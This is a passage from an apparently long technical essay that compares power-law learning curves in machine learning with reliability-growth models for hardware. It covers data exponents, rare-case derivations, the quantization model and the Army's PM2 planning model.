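The estimated exponent also depends on the fitting procedure. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted Hoffmann's formula to data recovered from the original study and obtained a data exponent of about 0.37. Halving the data term takes 12 times the data under the original fit and 6.5 times under the refit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on another collection of web text, assuming equal exponents for data and model size, and found 0.353.

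Smaller experiments extend the range further. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) used only the text statistics of a set of Wikipedia articles to predict an exponent of 0.185, and results from transformers trained on slices of that set matched the prediction. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports a mean exponent of 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.15, for a four-layer transformer trained on educational web pages.

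| Source | What the exponent describes | Data exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, words | total loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | total loss | 0.095 | 1,500 times |
| *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* | loss above the floor | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | loss due to limited training | 0.28 | 12 times |
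| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | loss due to limited training | 0.353 | 7 times |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | loss of a small transformer | 0.51 | 4 times |

All six rows are for predicting English text, yet their exponents differ by a factor of nearly eight. Growth exponents for hardware range from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the two ranges overlap almost entirely. Ranges this wide would overlap even if the processes had nothing in common.

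### Curves that bend or rise

More training data does not always reduce error. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) published a database of learning curves for 28 learning methods on as many as 265 data sets, mostly tables. They spaced the training-set sizes only about 9 per cent apart and repeated each measurement on 25 splits of the data. They called a curve ill-behaved if its error rose significantly with more data or it broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns.

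About 14 per cent of the curves were ill-behaved, compared with 8 per cent in an earlier, coarser version of the database. Some rose to a peak before falling again. For one classical method, the peak came when the number of examples roughly equalled the number of input variables. Other curves rose and had not come back down by the end of the data, and a few stayed level and then dropped suddenly. The typical squared error of a power-law fit was more than ten times as large for the curves that rose as for the others.

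Simple neural networks did worse than average, with 28 per cent of their curves ill-behaved, but putting the input variables on a standard scale largely solved this problem. Yan and colleagues also used default settings throughout, whereas Hestness and colleagues tuned every model. The smooth power law may therefore depend on competent training. A poorly set up learning method can get worse with more data, much as some equipment in service became less reliable with more use.

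Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, measured how reproducible a fitted exponent is. Following the same protocol, 127 graduate students independently trained classical models, not neural networks, on 18 data sets. They used seven nested subsets of the training data, from 1 per cent to all of it, and produced 1,648 fitted curves with floors. In 78 per cent of the curves, the fit explained more than 80 per cent of the variation. The median exponent among these good fits was 0.495.

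The exponent varied by about 14 per cent on average between students who had analysed the same data with the same method. They differed in details that the protocol left open, such as how to handle missing values. With an exponent of 0.495, a tenfold reduction requires about 105 times the data. Varying the exponent by 14 per cent in either direction gives a range of 60 to 220 times. This is still much narrower than the range in the five-failure hardware example, which was 16 to 10,000 times the test hours.

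In Ding's results, the choice of method did change the slope. The median exponent was 0.33 for random forests, which average many decision trees, and 0.83 for linear models. This limits the finding of Hestness and colleagues to the neural networks they compared. But the evidence is imperfect, because when three constants are fitted to seven points, a steeper slope with a higher floor can fit about as well as a shallower slope with a lower floor. The smallest data set also had only 303 rows, so its first training subset contained two or three examples.

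### How far extrapolation holds

A formula that fits every run in an experiment can still predict new runs badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) showed this with Hoffmann's data. The formula fitted well when all the runs were used. It was less accurate when fitted only to runs that used less computation, with a 50-fold gap between those runs and the ones being predicted, and its accuracy fell further as the gap widened.

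Their alternative calculates the expected loss of a simplified training process, including the noise from updating the model on small batches of examples. In their experiments, with models of up to 2 billion parameters, it outperformed Hoffmann's formula at up to 1,000 times the computation of the runs used for fitting. This suggests that knowing the mechanism can extend the range of a forecast, although the test was of computation and not data alone.

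Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, took a different route and made the formula more flexible. Their form lets the exponent change at one or more breaks. With a single break and only the amount of data varying, the error above the floor amounts to

B·n^(−b₁)·[1 + (n/n*)^(1/f)]^(−f(b₂ − b₁))

The curve is a power law with exponent b₁ well below n* and b₂ well above it. The constant f sets how gradually the exponent changes. The full version handles model size, training steps and other quantities together, and it includes terms that allow error to rise when a model trains too often on the same data. It has no single data exponent to compare with Duane's.

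Caballero and colleagues fitted several formulas, including a new one, to some of the runs in each experiment and used them to predict the rest. When data, training steps and model size all varied on ImageNet, a standard image-classification task, an older formula's predictions were typically off by 29 per cent and the new one's by 1.7 per cent. In a similar experiment on language, the typical errors were 6.4 and 0.8 per cent. The new formula gave the best predictions on 61 per cent of the image tasks and 89 per cent of the language tasks.

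With enough breaks, this formula can approximate any continuous positive curve, so a close fit alone is not evidence of a law. The accurate predictions are better evidence, but Caballero and colleagues showed their limit with a puzzle whose answer depends on 4 of 40 binary inputs. A network learning this puzzle makes no visible progress for its first few hundred steps. Even in a noiseless simulation, the formula predicted the curve beyond a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to that break. A straight line across three orders of magnitude therefore cannot rule out a break in the fourth, and this limits forecasts of very low error rates just as it limits a Duane plot.

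### Learning curves for driving models

Driving models can be compared more directly with hardware because they have countable failures as well as an average prediction error. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained networks to predict a human driver's path over the next three seconds from camera images. They used ten nested training sets, from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, and tested the networks on different geographical areas.

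The distance between the predicted and actual positions after three seconds fell towards a floor as training data increased, with a power-law exponent of 0.40. Forecasts from the smaller sets usually underestimated how much data was needed. Based on a curve fitted to sets of up to 2,048 hours, 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that took 8,192. The estimate for turns was only 2,789 hours, while the estimate for lane changes was too high, at 10,000.

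By 8,192 hours the curve was close to its floor. According to the fit, infinite data would have reduced the error by only about another 7 per cent. Naumann and colleagues estimated that a 5 per cent improvement would take about 273,000 more hours. A larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so the smaller network's size accounted for part of the slowdown.

They then let the networks drive in a simulator and measured the mean distance between failures, where a failure meant leaving the drivable area. This measure is like MTBF but uses distance instead of time. The mean distance increased until the training set reached 256 hours and then stayed at around one kilometre, even though the fitted prediction error fell by a further 16 per cent between 256 and 8,192 hours.

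One likely reason is that a network imitating good drivers sees few examples of recovery from its own mistakes. A small steering error takes it to an unfamiliar position, where it makes a larger error. But the test covered only two motorway scenarios, and simulated images differ from real ones. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a less abrupt pattern in another simulator, where collision and off-road rates fell along a curve and levelled off after about 20,000 training scenes.

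The most favourable evidence comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study by the robotaxi company Waymo. The study used 447,000 hours of human driving to train 84 models that predict how vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will move. Loss fell roughly as a power of training compute, over somewhat more than two orders of magnitude. A curve with a floor fitted clearly better than a straight line.

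This study gives no data exponent comparable with NVIDIA's, because model size and the number of training examples grew together. The optimal number of examples grew as computation to the power 0.44. The number of examples is also an uncertain measure of the amount of data, because the examples overlap. The 541 million examples came from 60 million 30-second recordings of traffic, or about nine per recording. Baniodeh and colleagues list this overlap among the possible causes of the apparent floor.

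In Waymo's simulator, the number of failed scenarios also fell roughly as a power of computation. Unlike the NVIDIA result, this suggests that failures can fall along with average loss when researchers change only the scale of training. A scenario counted as failed if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the count mixes dangerous driving with merely awkward driving. It also can't be converted into failures per mile, because the researchers selected the scenarios for interest and diversity. A parabola fitted their measures of prediction distance better than a power law did, and they cautioned that establishing a power law would require data spanning many more orders of magnitude.

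### Average loss and the rate of rare errors

Average loss can fall without any change in the number of failures. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80 in every case and, after more training, 0.95. Its cross-entropy falls from 0.22 to 0.05, a reduction of 77 per cent. But the model already chose the correct answer every time before the extra training, so its error count stays at zero.

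Rare errors are another difficulty because they barely affect an average. For example, a model might process a million road scenes, of which 100 contain an unusual hazard. The figures below are invented, but the improvement in average loss corresponds to a realistic data exponent of 0.33.

| | Trained on 1 million examples | Trained on 1 billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on 999,900 ordinary scenes | 0.200 | 0.020 |
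| Average loss on 100 hazardous scenes | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Average loss on all scenes | 0.2003 | 0.0203 |
| Hazards missed per million scenes | 95 | 93 |

With 1,000 times the data, the average loss falls by 90 per cent, but the number of missed hazards falls by only 2 per cent. The learning curve would look excellent, and it would barely change if the hazard problem were fixed, since eliminating all the loss on hazardous scenes in the first model would lower its average loss by only 0.15 per cent. A validation set of 10,000 scenes would contain about one such hazard, too few to measure the miss rate.

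Hardware failure totals can mislead in a similar way. If engineers remove many minor failure modes and leave a rare dangerous one, the system's failure intensity falls sharply while the danger remains. But every event in a hardware count is a failure, whereas average loss also depends on how confident the model is in its correct answers. A data exponent for loss and a growth exponent for failures therefore describe different quantities, even when their plotted lines look the same.

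Loss does not always predict how well a model performs on particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published attempts to make such predictions for language models. It found that the expected straight-line relationship fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that loss fell steadily with more data while performance on chemical tasks varied widely.

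*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this literature, cites a contrary study in which loss did correspond to capability across changes in scale and model design, as long as the training data came from the same source. That result supports using loss to compare models trained on the same data. It does not resolve the problem of rare errors, because an average task score can hide them just as average loss does. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends combining learning-curve forecasts with stress tests before deploying a model.

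In theory, typical errors and the chance of large errors can fall at very different rates as data grows. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data*, Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) studied linear regression, a much simpler method than a neural network. They compared normally distributed inputs with heavy-tailed ones, which occasionally take enormous values. The typical error falls as a power of the ratio of examples to input variables in both cases, and it falls faster with heavy-tailed inputs. But the chance of an error above a fixed size falls only in inverse proportion to the amount of data when inputs are heavy-tailed, whereas it falls exponentially when they are normal.

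Suppose one prediction in 370 has an error above some dangerous size, and the amount of data then grows tenfold. With normal inputs, the typical error shrinks by a factor of 3.2 and the chance of a dangerous error drops below one in 10^20. With extreme inputs, the typical error can shrink more, but the chance of a dangerous error drops only to about one in 3,700. Someone who saw only the typical errors would think the model with extreme inputs had improved more.

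## Theory: how rare cases produce a power law in both

The most obvious mechanism the two curves could share is that common problems surface early and rare ones late. Reliability engineers and machine learning researchers have both used a short calculation to derive a power law from this idea, mostly without citing each other.

### From a list of failure modes to a power law

Suppose a new system has many failure modes, numbered from the most frequent to the rarest. Mode i causes failures at random times, on average p_i times per hour, and engineers remove it completely the first time it appears. The probability that it has not appeared after T hours is e^(−p_i·T). While it remains, it adds p_i to the failure intensity. Its average contribution is therefore p_i·e^(−p_i·T), and adding up all the modes gives

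expected failure intensity = Σ p_i·e^(−p_i·T)

Each term in this sum falls exponentially, and if every mode had the same rate, the total would too. When the rates differ, the frequent modes soon drop out and leave rarer and rarer ones, so the total falls more and more slowly.

Suppose that the rates follow a power law, p_i = C·i^(−s), where C is the rate of the most frequent mode and s is the Zipf exponent. After T hours, testing has probably revealed the modes with rates well above 1/T and missed those with rates well below it. The boundary is where C·i^(−s) equals 1/T, at rank (CT)^(1/s). The rates of all modes beyond a rank r add up to about C·r^(1−s)/(s − 1). Substituting the boundary rank for r shows that the total rate of the modes beyond the boundary is approximately proportional to T^(−(s−1)/s).

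Replacing the sum with an integral confirms the exponent and supplies the constant:

expected failure intensity ≈ (1/s)·Γ(1 − 1/s)·C^(1/s)·T^(−(s−1)/s)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which contributes only a fixed number. The result is Duane's relation, with

α = (s − 1)/s, or equivalently s = 1/(1 − α)

Crow's shape parameter β equals 1/s. The derivation requires s to be greater than 1, because otherwise the rates in an endless list would add up to infinity.

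A growth exponent of 0.4 implies that s is about 1.67, and an exponent of 0.1, as in some of the shallower learning curves, implies about 1.11. At s = 1.67, the tenth mode is 46 times rarer than the first, and the modes beyond the thousandth cause 0.7 per cent of initial failures. At s = 1.11, the tenth mode is 13 times rarer than the first, and the modes beyond the thousandth cause 44 per cent of initial failures. Progress is slow in the second case because so many failures come from modes that rarely recur.

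For example, if s = 1.67 and the most frequent mode appears once every 10 hours, engineers would have removed about 35 modes after 1,000 hours, and the MTBF would be about 47 hours. After 10,000 hours, they would have removed about 140 modes, and the MTBF would be about 119 hours.

### Reliability models with unequal faults

Early models of software reliability assumed that every fault contributes equally to the failure rate. Littlewood's *Stochastic Reliability-Growth* (1981) challenged this assumption and proposed a model for both programs and hardware designs in which earlier fixes have a greater effect than later ones.

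In a report for NASA, *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, Miller (1985) showed that many existing models are special cases of the sum above and differ only in the list of rates. If the rates fall as i^(−s), the expected number of failures up to time T is Γ(1 − 1/s)·(CT)^(1/s), which Miller identified as the model of Duane and Crow.

Two sets of measurements help show which list is realistic, though both come from software. R. W. Phillips of IBM found that the number of design errors with a given rate was proportional to an inverse power of that rate, which fits the power-law list. But P. M. Nagel put each program in an experiment through 50 separate debugging runs to estimate the rate of each bug, and found that each rate was a roughly constant fraction of the next-highest, which fits a geometric list. A geometric list makes the failure intensity fall as 1/T,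 which is faster than almost any measured growth exponent implies.

| Failure rates of the faults | Failure intensity after long testing | Where the pattern appears |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | falls exponentially | early software models |
| A fixed number of random rates, drawn from an exponential distribution | falls as 1/T² on average | a special case of Littlewood's model |
| Each a constant fraction of the one before | falls as 1/T | Nagel's debugging runs |
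| Proportional to i^(−s) | falls as T^(−(s−1)/s) | Phillips's IBM data |

Miller also linked the list of faults to Crow's statistics. Real faults would not follow an exact formula, so he let their rates scatter randomly around the power-law pattern. If the scatter follows a Poisson process, the failure times follow Crow's model exactly. This partly answers the National Research Council's objection that failure intensity in Crow's model falls even if nobody changes the design. In Miller's version, the curve counts first appearances of faults, which become less frequent in any long test, although the equipment improves only if engineers remove the faults.

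The derivation assumes that faults act independently and appear at constant average rates, but both assumptions may not hold. Miller cites experiments at a NASA laboratory in which two bugs together could make a program fail more often than they would separately. In hardware, a part that wears out becomes more likely to fail with age, so its failure rate isn't constant.

### A learner that memorises

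In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest learner whose error falls as a power of the number of examples. In his model, each example is drawn from an infinite list of items, each with one correct label, and item i is drawn with probability θ_i. The learner stores each item it sees with its label, so it answers correctly when an item reappears and fails on any new one.

After n examples, the learner has missed item i with probability (1 − θ_i)^n. Its expected error is therefore

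error = Σ θ_i·(1 − θ_i)^n

For rare items, (1 − θ_i)^n is approximately e^(−θ_i·n), so the error is approximately the failure-mode sum with examples in place of hours. If θ_i falls as i^(−s), the error falls as n^(−(s−1)/s), the same exponent as before. Hutter points out that ecologists already use the same sum for the chance that the next specimen belongs to an undiscovered species.

Hutter recommends plotting the learner's average error since the start, which is less noisy than its current error and corresponds to the cumulative failure rate that Duane plotted. For a power-law list, the average error has the same exponent as the current error and is 1/(1 − b) times as large, just as the cumulative failure rate is 1/(1 − α) times the failure intensity.

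Averaging can also create a power law where there was none, as it can on a Duane plot. With m equally common items, the learner's current error falls exponentially, but its average error eventually falls as m/n.

Hutter tested the idea on real word frequencies from the first 20,469 words of a book. In this setup, the learning curve for any task of assigning words to categories depends only on how often each word occurs. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well at first, but with more examples the error fell faster than the power law.

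Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning. Its learner treats every new item as unknown, whereas a useful neural network answers correctly on inputs it has never seen. One could group similar inputs and treat each group as one item, but Hutter expects that the right grouping would change as data accumulated, which would alter the exponent. He does not know whether his formula holds outside the model.

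### Skills in place of cases

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced memorised items with skills called quanta, which can apply to many inputs. A quantum might be a fact, a grammar rule or the ability to continue a number sequence. They assumed that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used quanta first, and that the frequency of use of the i-th most used quantum is proportional to i^(−s).

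Suppose a network learns a quantum only after seeing τ examples that use it. In a training set of n examples, quantum i comes up about n·p_i times, so the last quantum learned has p_i = τ/n. Its rank is proportional to (n/τ)^(1/s), and the total loss from the unlearned quanta falls as n^(−(s−1)/s). If the network's size is the limit instead, and each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls as N^(−(s−1)), where N is the number of parameters.

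To check whether real networks could behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task out of 500 puzzles. Each puzzle asked whether the sum of three specific binary digits, out of 100, was odd or even. The frequency of the puzzles fell as a power law with exponent s = 1.4. The networks typically made no progress on a puzzle for a while and then solved it quite suddenly. They solved the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, from most to least common, but the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly.

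The experiment supports the mechanism better than it supports the formula. The number of puzzles learned grew with the data roughly as predicted, but when s was close to 1 the loss fell substantially faster than predicted. The exponent for training steps was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, partly because the time needed to learn a puzzle rose more slowly than its rarity. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a later study of such models, also found that the original model usually underestimates this exponent. A hardware test has no equivalent of this speed-up, because the average wait for a random failure is always the inverse of its rate.

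For real language, Michaud and colleagues used the Pythia models, whose loss fell as model size to the power −0.083. The frequencies of the quanta should therefore fall with s = 1.083. To estimate s separately, they took 10,000 words and word pieces that the smallest model predicted confidently. They grouped those for which training would adjust the model's parameters in similar ways, assuming that such predictions rely on the same skill. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing numerical sequences. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24.

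Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of this estimate at 0.2 or more, so it is compatible with 1.083. But the test could hardly have failed, because a range from 1.04 to 1.44 corresponds to data exponents from 0.04 to 0.31, which covers most of those measured for language. The method also underestimated s on the artificial puzzles, giving about 1.1 when the true value was known to be 1.4.

Some evidence also counts against the idea of separate skills. On most individual predictions, the models improved gradually over several sizes instead of suddenly at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such predictions depend on many quanta at once, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also compared exponents for data and model size across published studies and found the results too messy to support or contradict the theory.

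### What should change the exponent

In this theory, the exponent depends on the list of frequencies, not on how quickly anyone learns. If a network needs three examples of each skill instead of one, it needs three times as much data to reach the same error, but its learning curve keeps the same slope. Similarly, if engineers need to see a failure three times instead of once before they can diagnose it, the failure intensity at α = 0.4 is 55 per cent higher at any given time but falls with the same exponent.

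This fits the neural evidence better than the hardware evidence. In experiments by Hestness and colleagues, better network designs lowered the learning curves without making them steeper. In hardware, however, a vigorous test programme is supposed to raise the growth exponent. If it does, the exponent depends on more than the frequencies of failure modes.

Changing how often each situation occurs during training or testing should matter more. Novikov gives an example with four situations that make up 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of cases in use. A memorising learner with 20 training examples in those proportions would on average be unprepared for 2.4 per cent of cases. If each situation were equally common in training, the figure would drop to 0.3 per cent. With only two examples, equal proportions are worse, leaving the learner unprepared for 56 per cent of cases instead of 43.

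A severe hardware test could have a similar effect by making rare failure modes more frequent. Gates and colleagues did find higher growth exponents in tests designed to provoke failures. But the theory predicts a steeper line only if the severe conditions change the relative frequencies of the modes. Raising every rate by the same factor would speed up the process without making the line steeper.

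### A finite stock of faults

The derivation assumes infinitely many failure modes, but a real design may have a finite number of faults. For that case, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, derived an upper bound on the failure rate that holds whatever the rates of the individual faults.

A fault with rate λ contributes λ·e^(−λT) to the expected failure intensity after T hours. If λ is large, testing has almost certainly revealed the fault. If λ is small, the fault hardly matters. The worst case lies in between, where the derivative with respect to λ is zero:

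(1 − λT)·e^(−λT) = 0, so λ = 1/T

At this rate the contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more on average, so for N faults

expected failure intensity ≤ N/(eT)

For example, a system with 100 faults and 10,000 hours of testing would have an expected failure intensity of at most 0.0037 per hour, or an MTBF of at least 272 hours. Calculating this bound requires an estimate of the number of faults, N, but no failure data.

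The bound applies to an average over many possible tests and does not guarantee the result of any one test. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, illustrate this with a single fault at the worst-case rate. The fault has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the test, and if it does, the failure intensity is 1/T, almost three times the bound. The bound also assumes that the pattern of use stays the same and that engineers correct each fault immediately without affecting the others.

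The bound falls as 1/T, whereas Duane's relation with α = 0.4 falls only as T^(−0.4). The two are consistent if the list of faults is endless, because the number of faults with rates near the worst case then grows as T^(1/s), and multiplying this by 1/T gives the power law. With a fixed number of faults, the bound eventually drops below any curve with an exponent under 1. Nearly all measured growth exponents are under 1, so those curves cannot continue indefinitely if the number of faults is finite and the fixes are perfect.

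The table uses the earlier example, with s = 1.67, to compare an endless list of modes with one that stops after the thousandth, which appears about once in a million hours.

| Hours of testing | MTBF with an endless list (hours) | MTBF with 1,000 modes (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 119 | 145 |
| 100,000 | 299 | 531 |
| 1,000,000 | 751 | 6,300 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,900 | nearly 400 million |

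Up to 10,000 hours, the two systems are so similar that a slightly different growth exponent could hide the difference. After a million hours, the shorter list is running out, and that system's failure intensity falls roughly exponentially from then on. Hutter's word data stopped following a power law for the same reason, because a book contains a limited number of different words.

The last figure assumes that the list of failure modes is complete. If the system had one more failure mode, with a rate of one in 10 million hours, the expected failure intensity would correspond to an MTBF of about 25 million hours instead of nearly 400 million. The first 100,000 hours of testing would probably not reveal that mode. A finite stock of faults therefore makes very low failure rates possible in principle, but we cannot tell from a power-law record whether the stock is finite or how soon it will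 run out.

### Few direct comparisons

Novikov makes the closest direct comparison between the two fields. He derives the formula (s − 1)/s for a learner that masters each situation when it first occurs, and he notes that the same formula appears both in studies of debugging, assembly and repair and in neural network theory. He treats this as independent confirmation and says the time gap rules out borrowing. But his source for the industrial side is a 2026 paper he wrote with D. I. Grebenkov, which is later than Hutter's. He cites 84 works, none of them by Duane, Crow, Littlewood or Miller.

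Miller's report is better evidence of independent discovery, because it contains the hardware version of the result and predates Hutter by 36 years. Michaud and colleagues build on Hutter and cite no work on reliability growth. *Attention's Gravitational Field* (Zhang, 2026), a paper on language models, does cite Duane, but it uses his relation as an analogy for how one word's influence on another weakens with distance.

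Two independent derivations show that the mathematics is sound and easy to find, but not that hardware or neural networks meet the assumptions. Novikov warns that his model leaves out generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations, which is central to machine learning.

### Other routes to the same curve

A straight line on a Duane plot can come from averaging or from one bad defect, as the avionics records showed. Power-law learning curves can also be explained without rare cases, and some of these explanations have no obvious counterpart in hardware repair.

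*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) gives an explanation based on geometry. An image may consist of thousands of numbers, but realistic images vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the position of an object or the direction of the light. One can picture these images as points on a d-dimensional surface. A network that has learned the correct answers at its training points estimates the answers between them, and its error depends on the distance to the nearest training point.

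With n points spread evenly over the surface, this distance is proportional to n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. If the network approximates the correct answers by joining up flat pieces, its error grows as the square of the distance. A loss that squares the error then grows as the fourth power, which gives

loss ∝ n^(−4/d)

A surface with 10 dimensions gives a data exponent of 0.4, and one with 40 gives 0.1. The rare-case theory gives the same exponents with s = 1.67 and s = 1.11. Here, though, the curve falls because the gaps between examples shrink everywhere, and no region of the surface is rarer than any other.

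Bahri and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained to imitate another network, where they could set the number of dimensions, and the exponents matched its predictions. The relationship was less clear for standard image collections. Merging image categories into broader ones also left the exponent unchanged, whereas changing the images or adding noise to them affected it strongly. Both theories attribute the exponent to the data, so this result is consistent with both.

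In a second version of their argument, which more closely resembles a list of failure modes, the correct answers combine many independent patterns, and the strength of the ith strongest pattern falls as i^(−s). With n examples, a simple kind of network can learn roughly the n strongest patterns, and the loss from the rest falls as n^(−(s−1)). At s = 1.4 the exponent is 0.4, compared with 0.29 for a list of cases that the learner must encounter one at a time. The exponents differ because every example contains some information about every pattern, while a failure on the test bench usually reveals only its own cause. Knowing s for a power law in the data is therefore not enough to determine the exponent of the learning curve.

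The data may also have several layers of rules. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with artificial data in which a few symbols expand into longer strings according to a grammar. A network can infer the rules from which symbols occur together, without being trained on every string. When the rules are equally common, the learning curve is S-shaped instead of a power law. The steep part comes at around v·m^L examples, where v is the number of symbols, m the number of ways to expand each one and L the number of layers. With 10 symbols, 4 expansions and 3 layers, that is 640 examples.

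D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2026), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, looked for the cause in the training method. Many settings of a network's parameters may fit the same training data, and implicit bias is a training method's tendency to arrive at some of these settings rather than others. They studied a perceptron, a simple network that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. It had to reproduce another perceptron's answers on random strings of +1 and −1, all equally likely.

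With a standard loss function, the perceptron's weights keep growing during training. D'Amico and colleagues measured the ratio of its error to that of a simple learning rule. Up to a point, this ratio fell as the overall size of the weights to the power −1/2. The best size for the weights grew in proportion to the amount of data, n, so the ratio at that size falls as n^(−1/2). The simple rule's error also falls as n^(−1/2), so the perceptron's error falls roughly as 1/n.

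This example shows that a power law does not imply rare cases, because no input in the task is rarer than any other. But its exponent of about 1 is much larger than those of large language models, so it does not explain their curves. D'Amico and colleagues found similar patterns in three kinds of deep network trained on images, with exponents that depended on the training method. Those image collections include unusual pictures, so rare cases could still account for part of the decline.

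## Theory: how a repair differs from a training update

In the rare-case derivation, a repair permanently removes a failure mode the first time it occurs, and a learner masters a case the first time it sees it. In practice, engineers often reduce a failure mode's rate without eliminating it, and a single training update changes a network's parameters only slightly.

### Fixes that only partly work

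The harm done by a weak fix depends on whether engineers return to it. In the earlier system, which has a growth exponent of 0.4, the most frequent failure mode appears once every 10 hours and the initial MTBF is 4.7 hours. Suppose each fix removes 80 per cent of a mode's current failure rate. Engineers could fix each mode only once, or fix it again every time it recurs.

| Hours of testing | MTBF with perfect fixes (hours) | MTBF with one 80 per cent fix per mode | MTBF with an 80 per cent fix at every recurrence |
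|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47 | 17 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 119 | 20 | 88 |
| 100,000 | 299 | 22 | 221 |
| 1,000,000 | 751 | 23 | 554 |

If each failure mode is fixed only once, it keeps a fifth of its original rate permanently, so the MTBF never exceeds 23.5 hours. Fixing modes each time they recur preserves the power law, because a frequent mode soon recurs and is fixed again, until its rate is too low to matter much. The failure intensity at any given time is about 35 per cent higher than with perfect fixes, but it falls with the same exponent.

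Training is more like the last column, because a network gets another small correction each time a case comes up. Military planners assume something closer to the middle column.

### The Army's planning model

The planning model that the Army made its default in 2011 is called PM2, short for Planning Model based on Projection Methodology. In the Department of Defense handbook it has three main inputs besides test time and the target:

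- M, the initial MTBF
- MS, the management strategy, which is the share of the initial failure intensity that comes from modes engineers will fix if testing reveals them
- μ, the average fix effectiveness

The remaining share, 1 − MS, comes from modes that engineers won't fix, such as those in off-the-shelf commercial equipment. Because a few frequent modes can make up most of the failure intensity, an MS of 0.95 doesn't mean that engineers fix 95 per cent of the modes.

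PM2 has a large number of failure modes whose rates vary at random. After t hours of testing, the correctable modes that have not yet appeared contribute

h(t) = MS·λ/(1 + gt)

where λ is the initial failure intensity, 1/M, and g sets how quickly testing reveals the modes. The total failure intensity adds up the modes that nobody will fix, what is left of the modes that engineers have fixed, and the modes that nobody has seen:

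failure intensity = (1 − MS)·λ + (1 − μ)·[MS·λ − h(t)] + h(t)

Collecting terms gives

failure intensity = λ·(1 − MS·μ) + λ·MS·μ/(1 + gt)

The second term shrinks towards zero as testing continues, and the first never changes. Inverting the first term gives the growth potential:

growth potential = M/(1 − MS·μ)

PM2 therefore has the form of a learning curve with an error floor, and at long test times the part above the floor falls with an exponent of 1. Over a short record, it could be mistaken for Duane's relation. With MS at 0.95 and μ at 0.8, its slope on logarithmic axes stays between 0.27 and 0.34 while test time grows more than eightfold. The upper value equals the handbook's average growth exponent for past systems measured by time or distance.

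### How high the ceiling is

The handbook cites a 1990 study by Ellner and Trapnell, in which historical fix effectiveness averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, though software fixes may be more effective. For the newly developed part of a system, the Department of Defense says that MS typically has to be at least 0.90, and that planning on more than 0.96 is unwise for most systems.

| MS | Fix effectiveness | Growth potential as a multiple of the initial MTBF |
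|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.55 (lowest historical value) | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 (historical average) | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 (the handbook's worked example) | 4.2 |
| 0.96 | 0.85 (highest historical value) | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50 |

In the handbook's other historical data, a system's initial MTBF averaged 30 per cent of its mature MTBF. That implies growth by a factor of 3.3, slightly above the ceiling of 3.0 for average fixes. Perhaps the fixes worked better than estimated, or some of the growth came from replacing weak parts. The National Research Council also considers values for fix effectiveness inherently subjective and uncertain.

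In the worked example, planners want to raise the MTBF from 25 hours to 90. The growth potential is 104 hours, so the goal is 86 per cent of the ceiling, above the handbook's rule of thumb of 60 to 80 per cent. Testing would have to reveal modes that account for 95 per cent of the correctable failure intensity. Under PM2, raising the goal from 90 hours to 100 would take almost four times the test time, compared with 36 per cent more under Duane's relation with an exponent of 0.34. No amount of testing would reach 110 hours under PM2, whereas a longer test would be enough under Duane's relation. This is why the Pentagon's test office, in *Reliability Growth – Guidance*, tells programmes to calculate their growth potential and check that the requirement is achievable.

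The ceiling is severe for ultra-high reliability. Going from one failure in 1,000 hours to one in a billion hours requires 1 − MS·μ to be no more than one in a million. Even with MS and μ both at 0.99, the MTBF could not exceed about 50,000 hours.

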